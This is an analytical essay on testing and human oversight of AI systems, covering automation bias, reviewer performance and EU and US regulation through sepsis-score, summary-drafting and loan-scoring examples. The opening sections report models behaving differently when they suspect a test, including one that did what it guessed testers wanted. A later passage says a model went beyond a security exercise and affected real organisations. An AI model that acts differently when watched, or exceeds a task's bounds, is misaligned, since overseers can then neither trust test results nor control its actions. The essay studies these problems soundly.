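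As cheema points out, the system card gives little idea of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

There is evidence that suspecting a test can make a model act more safely, and evidence that it can make a model act less safely. In the *SayDo* robot tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. Tests may therefore underestimate danger, though the episodes that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious hazards. In another episode, a model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, but that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and it did so. Overall, *SayDo* found that suspecting a test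 had no systematic effect on outcomes.

OpenAI found, somewhat to its surprise, that models which often reasoned about what they were expected to do in tests respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better in tests also tended to do better in real use. If that holds generally, tests can still show which of two models is safer, even though they can't give a trustworthy failure rate for either.

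More trials don't solve this problem, because even 30,000 tests without a failure may show only how the model behaves when it thinks it may be in a test. More realistic tests help, but OpenAI notes that newer models may easily recognise a test as artificial even if it seemed real to the previous generation. Replaying real conversations doesn't fully solve the problem either, because mistakes in the simulated tool responses can reveal that it is a test.

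### What a narrower assistant gets back

The best objection to this comparison is that it makes narrow systems look better than they are. Epic's first sepsis model and Amsterdam's fraud detector both did worse in later trials than their developers' tests had suggested. A clear target doesn't help much if it is the wrong one. Wang and colleagues themselves say that testing task-specific systems still involves technical and institutional problems.

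Most of the assistant's disadvantages also come from letting people ask it anything. Suppose the hospital removes the chat window and has the assistant only draft discharge summaries, from a fixed set of notes with a fixed instruction. The test now has a target, which is a summary that includes what the next doctor needs and contradicts nothing in the record. Its scope is bounded because the inputs are patient records, and the hospital can monitor how those change. The hospital can make results more reproducible by keeping to one version of the model and repeating the test whenever the model changes, as Stanford does with its automations. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' argument, since they object to testing a model in isolation from its use but accept that testing the two together can reveal concrete harms.

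I think the only remaining reasons to treat such an assistant as untestable would be two problems that narrowing doesn't solve.

Generative output can take much longer to check than a narrow system's predictions. Researchers could check Epic's second sepsis model against more than 200,000 hospital visits because a computer can compare a score with a recorded diagnosis. To find omissions in an AI-written summary, someone has to read the patient's notes. If that takes a clinician half an hour, 300 summaries take 150 hours, and clinicians may have to repeat the work for a new version of the model.

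The second is that a test of outputs can't measure what happens to the people who use them, which is a problem for sepsis scores too. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, give the example of a school where teachers and students gradually stop using their own judgement because a chatbot is available. No single answer from the chatbot would reveal this. They propose asking people in a particular setting what worries them, identifying behaviour that researchers can observe for each worry, such as how carefully teachers review the chatbot's material, and tracking it over time. They acknowledge that many teams lack the resources to do this alone. A hospital could start more simply by recording how often doctors change a draft summary before signing it and whether that falls as they get used to the assistant.

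## What human reviewers can catch

If doctors stop changing the assistant's drafts, the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them closely, and a count of edits can't show which. How much a reviewer catches also depends on what there is to inspect, which differs greatly between a score and a draft.

A nurse who sees a sepsis score of 40 can examine the patient and decide whether to follow the score, but can't correct it, and learns only later, if at all, whether it was right. A doctor reviewing a draft summary can read every sentence and fix errors immediately, but has to find a claim in the record to check it. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis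 of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, which found that editing an AI reply may take longer than writing one from scratch.

### Whether people and AI do better together

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

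(average of one group − average of the other) / (standard deviation of the scores).

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments resemble human review.

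The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose among set options (g = −0.27). The estimate for creation tasks, where the answer was open, was positive (g = 0.19). Its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero, but the two kinds of task did differ by a statistically significant amount. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, and nearly all the experiments predate current models. The experiments also measured the quality of the finished work, which can improve without anyone catching an error.

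Who was better at the task to begin with mattered even more. When the person was stronger, the person and the AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was stronger, they did worse together than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people managed 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. If so, review works worst when the system predicts better than an organisation's staff, which is the situation that most often leads the organisation to buy a scoring system.

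In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI only. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, and almost none of the studies were in the earlier set.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Together, compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
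| Together, compared with the better of the two | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Comparisons behind the last figure | 370 | 171 |

Leaving out the outlying experiments reduces the last loss to −0.20. In 2024 the researchers thought generative AI was a promising way to get better combinations, but on average it hasn't been so far. This average doesn't establish how well people correct drafts, because a generative model can also help with a decision. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with an LLM scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while the LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

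One objection is that most experiments never gave people a chance to learn when the AI is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Where people saw the AI's explanations but no right answers, humans and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Where people saw both, the estimate was 0.30, though its interval includes zero. No study had varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the experiments could explain the results. Still, a hospital could easily tell nurses which of last week's sepsis alerts were right.

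### Following advice that is wrong

People often accept a machine's suggestion with less scrutiny than they would give the same case if they judged it alone. Researchers call this automation bias. It includes acting on bad advice and failing to act because the machine gave no advice.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment, published in July 2026, in which ten readers examined mammograms without help and, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas and rates them out of 100. Among cancers the tool missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they looked slightly less at these images. But when the tool marked something harmless, they cleared more healthy patients than they had without it. Readers can examine and reject a false mark, but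 nothing prompts them to check an area the tool has wrongly left unmarked.

The researchers chose cases so that the tool was wrong on 28 of 60, far more often than it would be in a clinic. Suppose a tool misses 10% of cancers. If we treat the medians as averages, the 32-point drop means that readers would miss 3.2 more cancers in every hundred. They would make up for those misses if the tool helped them find an extra 3.6% of the other 90. So the experiment shows that readers are a weak safeguard against the tool's misses, but it can't show that screening is worse with the tool.

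Experience only partly helps reviewers catch wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested categories for 40 mammograms, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility.

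Biro and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on text, using replies to patients' messages. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors, and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal properly with each error, and between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited, according to epocrates.

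These experiments can't show whether people trust text more than scores, because the tasks were too different. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent wording makes the bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to a system as its output became harder to verify.

Review can also work well. *For the record* cites a study of notes made by speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcripts are easier to check than most drafts, though. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a live trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The trial found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help, so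 the doctors were probably not copying its assessments. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilots of AI-drafted messages, nearly all drafts needed editing before clinicians sent them, but a clinician who corrects a draft's tone can still miss a wrong dose.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Many laws allow a risky algorithm if a person oversees it. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and guidance documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

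Green first argues that people can't do what these policies expect. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Officials with real discretion often use it badly. US judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In some experiments, explanations meant to make oversight meaningful increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Green also points out that judging a prediction can be harder than making one, and that agencies give this job to the people the algorithm was meant to outperform.

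The second claim is that oversight rules themselves do harm, because they make a faulty tool look safe. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have given the same one without the score. Green observes that a score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so. Oversight also shifts blame from the tool to the people using it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

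European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues later found something similar in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals choose between pairs of applicants. Some received advice from a model that used gender and nationality, others from one that didn't. The two groups followed the advice equally often, even though the researchers had warned the first group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. One reason may be that participants earned more if the applicant they chose did well, and the discriminatory model was more accurate. This makes the experiment a less clean test of automation bias, but real recruiters have similar incentives, and in interviews participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

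*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who approves everything without real judgement isn't an overseer, since an overseer must be prepared and in a position to step in. That definition is sensible, but it doesn't refute Green's evidence, much of which concerns people who could step in and did so badly.

Averages hide the reviewers and cases for which human review works. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently by picking out relevant information that it lacked. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a way to find such cases. They sort patients into groups within which no available model can tell who is ill, then check whether doctors' judgements can. Where they can, the doctors must be using something the models can't. In one X-ray task, this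 was true for nearly 30% of patients, so a hospital could send those patients to a doctor and rely on the model for the rest.

Green might not object. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must publish evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that its overseers improve decisions, and must win public approval. Walter (2023) likewise recommends human overseers only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The main remaining dispute is over who has to produce the evidence, and I think Green is right that it should be the organisation that wants to use the tool.

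Green's argument is also narrower than it can sound, because nearly all of the evidence concerns predictions, where the reviewer has no answer to compare with the score. Reviewers of drafts can reliably catch an invented citation if they take the trouble, because looking up a court case is much easier than writing a legal brief. But Green's point also holds for drafts when the error is an omission, such as a missing allergy.

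### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and credit. Providers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) sets out, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do
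- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override it
- stop the system

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately verify a match. The text quoted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) lets governments waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

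Most of the list sets out what an overseer must be able to do, without requiring any particular result. A provider can supply a clear display and a stop button, and the employer can run a course on automation bias, without anyone catching an error. Green cites evidence that the bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the output. Regulators could use the word "effectively" to ask for more. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* interprets this wording as a stronger protection than Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so it seems to require only that a person take part.

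Human review is harder to apply to AI agents, since an agent may finish acting before anyone thinks to stop it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to an agent's behaviour isn't enough for effective oversight, Article 14 also obliges providers to design for oversight that anticipates that behaviour.

### Checks that suit scores

Reviewing scores one at a time can't reveal a bias like the one in the hospital cost score, so the main check has to be an audit that compares many scores with later outcomes, separately for each group of people affected. The audit should also cover the reviewers. If staff record each override, the hospital can find out whether patients did better after an override. A lender can also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, to find out how many repay.

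Appeals bring in information that neither the model nor the reviewer has, because the person affected often knows which fact in the file is wrong. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), the AI Act lets people complain to regulators and obtain an explanation of decisions that significantly affect their rights. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know how to appeal or can't afford to. An agency can partly address this by reopening a random sample of cases that nobody appealed.

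What a score can trigger by itself should also be limited. A high sepsis score could safely trigger a repeat blood test, since a mistake would do little harm, but a fraud score alone shouldn't stop someone's benefits. If a person has to decide, it helps to ask for their judgement before showing them the score. In a bail experiment described in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people predicted most accurately when they made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's. They were still far less accurate than the algorithm alone, so asking for their judgement first is most worthwhile where the reviewer has information the model lacks.

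### Checks that suit drafts and actions

Reviewers can rarely audit a discharge summary against a later outcome, so someone has to review it before it is used. The organisation can speed up that review by linking each claim to the note it came from, so that a doctor can check the claim in seconds.

Links don't show what a summary has left out, though. To catch omissions, a doctor could start from the record and use a short list of items that every summary must cover, such as allergies, medication changes and pending test results. Part of the open-ended review would then become a check against a fixed list.

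A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and correcting any the reviewers miss before it sends the drafts out. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and also find 35 real ones, the drafts probably contained about 35/0.7 = 50 real errors, of which the reviewers missed about 15. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and realistic omissions are particularly hard to plant.

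For agents, the equivalent of review before use is requiring a person to approve any irreversible action, such as sending a payment or deleting records, before the agent takes it. The list of actions that need approval needs to be short, because an employee who approves 200 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, will probably soon stop reading them.

Some systems need both sets of checks. If a chatbot scores loan applicants and writes a paragraph of reasons for each, a loan officer can check the facts in the paragraph against the application. But the bank would still need to audit who repaid, because the score can be biased even if every statement in the paragraph is true.

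### When there is too much to review

At 4.5 minutes a draft, one person can check about 100 drafts in a 7.5-hour working day. A hospital that produces 1,000 drafts a day would need ten full-time reviewers. Alternatively, a second model could read every draft and pass the suspicious ones to people.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and the checking model flags 80% of these along with 10% of the sound ones. People then have 135 drafts to read, 40 with serious errors and 95 without, which takes about ten hours instead of 75. The other 865 go out unread, and ten of them contain a serious error. Having people glance at the unflagged drafts may not help much, for the same reason the mammogram readers missed cancers the tool hadn't marked.

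The 2026 analysis of human–AI experiments used models to check other models' work. OpenAI models screened 15,495 records and read the promising papers in full. One of Anthropic's models then rechecked a random sample of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data. Because the sample was so small, nearly 10% of papers could still contain such an error, by the calculation used earlier for test cases. That would be about 40 of the 420 papers, or more if the checking model missed some errors.

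Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they call this a sanity check and want larger audits by independent people. As a checker, they chose a model from a different company's family, but they warn that models from different families may still make similar mistakes.

So people need to keep reading a random sample of what the checking model has passed, without being told that it passed. In the hospital example, reading 100 such drafts a day would take one person's full working day and find about one serious error, if the reader recognises it. The work is tedious and finds little on most days, so a manager looking for savings may well cut it first. Without it, the hospital would have no direct evidence of how many errors its checking model lets through.

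## Regulating the use or regulating the model

A law that requires testing or human review must specify which systems it covers. Lawmakers can attach duties to a use, such as deciding who gets a loan, so that a lender has the same duties whatever software it buys. Or they can attach duties to a model, so that its developer must meet them before anyone has chosen a use. The choice matters a lot for a chatbot, which has many uses, but hardly at all for a sepsis score, which has only one. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes both approaches.

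### High-risk uses in the EU

Under the Act, companies that supply high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records and design for human oversight. A system can be high-risk either because it is part of a product that already needs an independent safety check, such as a lift, or because its intended purpose is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. That list includes hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits.

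The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider is roughly the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. How the system works inside has little bearing on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) includes two kinds of work scheduling that could run on the same optimiser. It treats a program as high-risk if it ranks workers by punctuality and customer ratings and gives the best of them the most important shifts, but not if it assigns tasks by workers' stated availability.

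The same goes for generative systems. The Commission would exempt a writing assistant that polishes a manager's finished promotion report, because the manager has already made the judgement. An assistant that wrote the evaluation itself would probably not be exempt.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) lists this exemption as one of four in Article 6(3) of the Act. The others cover narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, and software that detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing human assessment. A system that profiles people does not qualify for any of the four.

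The Commission's draft also exempts software that transcribes and summarises an interview with a benefits applicant, provided the caseworker is present and can check the summary. A caseworker who took part in the conversation should notice an omission more easily than a doctor reading a draft about a long hospital stay. But the experiment with AI-written replies to patients showed that people who can check a draft don't always do so.

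Chatbots are difficult to classify because their providers often don't describe a particular purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. DLA Piper thinks this standard may be hard to meet, since many providers market their chatbots for recruitment and other listed uses. The guidelines are only a draft, and even a final version wouldn't bind the courts.

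Companies also have more time to meet the high-risk duties. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### General-purpose models in the EU

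A second set of duties applies to general-purpose models, however they are used. The Act defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that listing those tasks is not feasible and set out a two-part test instead. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

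By a common rule of thumb, training takes

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

operations. A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches 10²³ after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose the threshold to match models of about this size trained on a large amount of data. Its earlier draft had set the threshold ten times lower, as Freshfields notes.

The Commission allows for the test being wrong in both directions. Like a transcription model, a model that only generates songs is not general-purpose, even at 10²⁴ operations. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it is good at many different tasks.

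Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, which a model with 100 billion parameters would reach on the same 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that its model isn't among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

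| EU category | What puts a system or model in it | Main duties | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system, listed use | Its intended purpose | Manage risks, check data, keep records, design for oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk system, regulated product | Its role in the product's safety, or being such a product itself | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model | Range of tasks, usually judged by compute and type of output | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright, summarise the training data | 2 August 2025 |
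| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Leading capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Also test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft | 2 August 2025 |

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of free, open-source models can skip some of the documentation unless their models carry systemic risk.

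### Optimisation software that doesn't count as AI

Some optimisation systems fall outside the Act. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI exclude certain programs that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. They also exclude basic data processing, classical heuristics (hand-written problem-solving rules) and simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

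One of its examples is a satellite operator that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and divide power and bandwidth among the satellite's transponders, the devices that relay signals. The Commission's reasons are that the system performs about as well as established methods and that its adjustments only improve its computational performance. The Commission also treats a method's long-established use as a sign that it is only basic data processing.

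The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, objects that this contradicts the Act. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that a system's ability to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that any one of the three should be enough to take a system beyond basic data processing. Yet the Commission accepts that these optimisation systems can infer and still calls them basic data processing. ICCL also finds it strange to exclude a method because of its age or performance. It published these objections in February 2025, and the Commission kept the disputed passages in the version dated that July.

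The argument matters in practice because the Commission names logistic regression among the established methods. Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default, so a lender might claim that its credit score isn't AI. On ICCL's narrower reading of the exclusion, the Act doesn't cover logistic regression when it speeds up an optimisation program, but does cover it when an agency uses it to decide who gets benefits. That reading seems better, since the Commission distinguishes between making a calculation faster and adjusting how a system makes decisions.

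The exclusion for simple prediction could reach even further. The Commission applies it to any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". A formula using two facts about a defendant predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Taken literally, the wording could exclude COMPAS because its predictions are so poor that a simple formula nearly matches them. The Commission probably didn't intend this, since its examples are trivial forecasts based on averages.

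The exclusion therefore depends more on a system's complexity than on its risk. Complexity somewhat affects risk, because people can read a short rule and argue with it, but the harm from a wrong decision depends mostly on what is being decided. The Montreal endoscopy scheduler and the satellite system both use machine learning to estimate a quantity and then optimise an allocation. Misallocating bandwidth slows someone's connection, but a badly allocated appointment can delay a cancer diagnosis.

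The exclusion makes no difference for most of the software it covers. The Commission says that the Act imposes no duties for the vast majority of AI systems, and other laws, such as those on discrimination, apply whether or not a program counts as AI. The exclusion matters mainly for simple programs with high-risk uses. A regulator worried only about harm could drop it for those uses and lose little.

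### The case for regulating uses

Wang and colleagues divide AI into task-specific and general-purpose systems, and think regulators should usually start from what a system does and its consequences. One set of rules on fairness, explanation and privacy can cover many task-specific systems, because their risks are similar. The risks of a general-purpose model vary with its use. A tool that drafts contracts may reveal a client's secrets, and one that writes code may introduce security flaws. A rule for the model behind both tools has to leave out these details, which makes it "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

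Some proposed laws fit neither kind of system well. A New Mexico bill covered systems that produce content, but it required disclosure of the factors in the data that produced an output, which a lender can list for a credit score but nobody can list for a chatbot's paragraph. A New York bill defined AI as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, but its rules against stealing model weights (a model's learned parameters) were clearly meant for generative models.

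Because general-purpose models have no single use to regulate, regulators rely on measurable properties such as training compute. Compute is a proxy for risk, just as medical costs were a proxy for health needs in the hospital risk score. A compute threshold can miss a small program that spreads misinformation and catch a large climate model that harms nobody. It also becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute.

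Companies may also change their methods to avoid a technical rule. The EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations instead. This produced commercially useful crops that the rule didn't cover, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that these may be at least as risky. An AI company could similarly stop training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations to stay below a threshold. The EU has partly dealt with this problem, because its thresholds only create presumptions and the Commission can designate smaller models. But officials then have to assess each model's abilities, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

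Responsibility is also harder to assign for a general-purpose model. The developer and buyer of a sepsis score both know what it is for, and often work on it together. One company may train a general-purpose model, another fine-tune it, a third build it into a product and a fourth use that product on the public. Courts usually limit liability to harm that a company could have foreseen, and they don't hold telephone makers liable for crimes people plan by phone.

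Under US product law, a company that supplies a part is generally liable only if the part itself was defective or the company took a substantial role in fitting it. That works for a car's brakes, which an investigator can remove and inspect. But fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a court may be unable to separate the original developer's contribution from later ones. Wang and colleagues point out that developers keep access to core parts of the system and have great influence over everyone who builds on it, so they don't conclude that developers should escape responsibility.

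They would allow rules based on technical properties under three conditions:

1. Regulating the use is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and it results from the technology's existence or configuration.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

Their examples include requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people who haven't consented. Such images are already common, and people can make them instantly and cheaply, so taking them down afterwards comes too late for the victim. Mortgage scoring would fail the first condition because regulators can inspect the lender.

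### The case for regulating models

Rules on use work best when the user is an organisation that can be inspected and fined. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon won't comply with requirements such as filing a risk assessment, and punishing them afterwards won't undo the deaths they caused. Wang and colleagues accept that this kind of harm can justify acting before a model's release, as governments do with nuclear plants.

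Regulating the model also means supervising fewer companies, because training a large general-purpose model takes roughly 100 times as much compute as earlier systems did, and few developers can afford it. Regulators can check compute more easily than they can check what millions of people type. A safeguard the developer adds also reaches every product built on the model, at least while the developer controls access to it. Anyone who can download the model's weights may be able to remove the safeguard.

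Before there is any use to regulate, developers copy books and articles to train a model, and they store weights that criminals might steal. The EU's duties on copyright and security concern the developer's own conduct, so the objection that models have no common use doesn't apply to these duties. Models can also cause harm during testing. No lender or hospital had chosen to use Claude Mythos 5 on the real organisations it affected when it went beyond a security exercise.

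The harder question is whether anyone can assess a model's dangers without knowing how people will use it. A Californian bill, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess whether a model could reasonably cause or materially enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that the answer depends on the users, the product and the organisation around it. This objection is strong for harms like unfair lending but weaker for expert-level answers to dangerous questions, because a tester can ask those questions directly. Passing such a test still wouldn't prove that the model is safe, especially if it recognises that it is being tested.

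Wang and colleagues also recommend looking at every step between a bad intention and the harm, a sequence they call a risk chain. A would-be attacker with a pathogen's design still needs biological materials, a laboratory and the skill to grow and spread the organism. Regulators can screen orders for materials and license researchers, and they should ask which of these barriers AI weakens. For example, if a model explains laboratory methods well, rules that rely on keeping those methods secret will stop working, but controls on materials may still work.

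There are fewer such barriers to a cyberattack, because the attacker needs a computer and a target, and a model can supply much of the skill. So the argument for controlling the model itself is probably stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, even though the worst biological attack could kill far more people.

### Both approaches in US law

US states have mostly regulated either the most advanced models or particular uses of generative AI, such as companion chatbots. National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) classes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws on the most advanced models. The Illinois law requires certain large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and, from 2028, undergo yearly independent audits.

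Colorado instead regulates decisions. Its 2024 law, the first comprehensive state law on AI, never took effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions in seven areas, including employment, housing, health care and lending. A tool materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, for instance by scoring or ranking people.

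Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) compares the state's old and new laws. The old law would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination, a risk management programme and yearly impact assessments. The new one gives rights to individuals instead. An organisation must tell people that it uses such a tool and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain the decision and the tool's part in it. People can then correct inaccurate personal data, but not a score or prediction, and ask for a human review to the extent that this is commercially reasonable.

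The reviewer must be trained, be able to overrule the decision and not simply defer to the tool. Colorado also doesn't exempt a decision just because a person reviewed it. California's privacy rules on automated decisions do exempt tools whose output gets meaningful human review, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026). Colorado's approach is safer because reviewers often follow wrong advice.

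It is less clear when Colorado will enforce the law. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October 2026, and a federal court order bars the attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period. The attorney general has also promised to focus on egregious and intentional violations. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around.

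Efforts in Congress to regulate AI have faltered, according to National Law Review, so developers have to follow separate state laws. The three state laws on advanced models differ in scope and thresholds.

### A chatbot that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank rents a large language model and instructs it to score mortgage applicants from 0 to 100. A loan officer sees the score and makes the final decision.

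In the EU this system would be high-risk, because its purpose is to assess whether people can and will repay. The officer's involvement wouldn't change that, since credit scoring almost certainly counts as profiling, which rules out the exemptions. The bank would be the provider because it built the scoring tool for its own use. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses, so the high-risk duties wouldn't apply until December 2027.

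If loan officers paste applications into an ordinary chatbot, who has the provider's duties depends on how the vendor describes its product. Under the European Commission's draft, a vendor that advertises the chatbot for almost any purpose has supplied a high-risk system. If the vendor clearly excludes credit decisions in all its materials, the bank has changed the intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. Vendors therefore have a good reason to exclude lending. The bank would then be responsible for a model whose training data it has never seen, so the documentation that model developers must supply would be useful to it.

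Fine-tuning the model wouldn't normally make the bank responsible for the model as well. It would do so only if it used more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original model has 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ operations to train, and the bank fine-tunes it on a million past applications of 1,000 tokens each. By the rule of thumb above, this takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The bank would need over 5,000 times as much compute to reach a third of the original.

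A small change in how a model is used can matter more than any change to the model itself. The European Commission's draft treats mortgages and ordinary consumer credit as essential services, but not loans for holidays. If a chatbot scored the same person equally badly for a mortgage and a holiday loan, only the mortgage score would be high-risk. This distinction is reasonable because losing a home is worse than missing a holiday.

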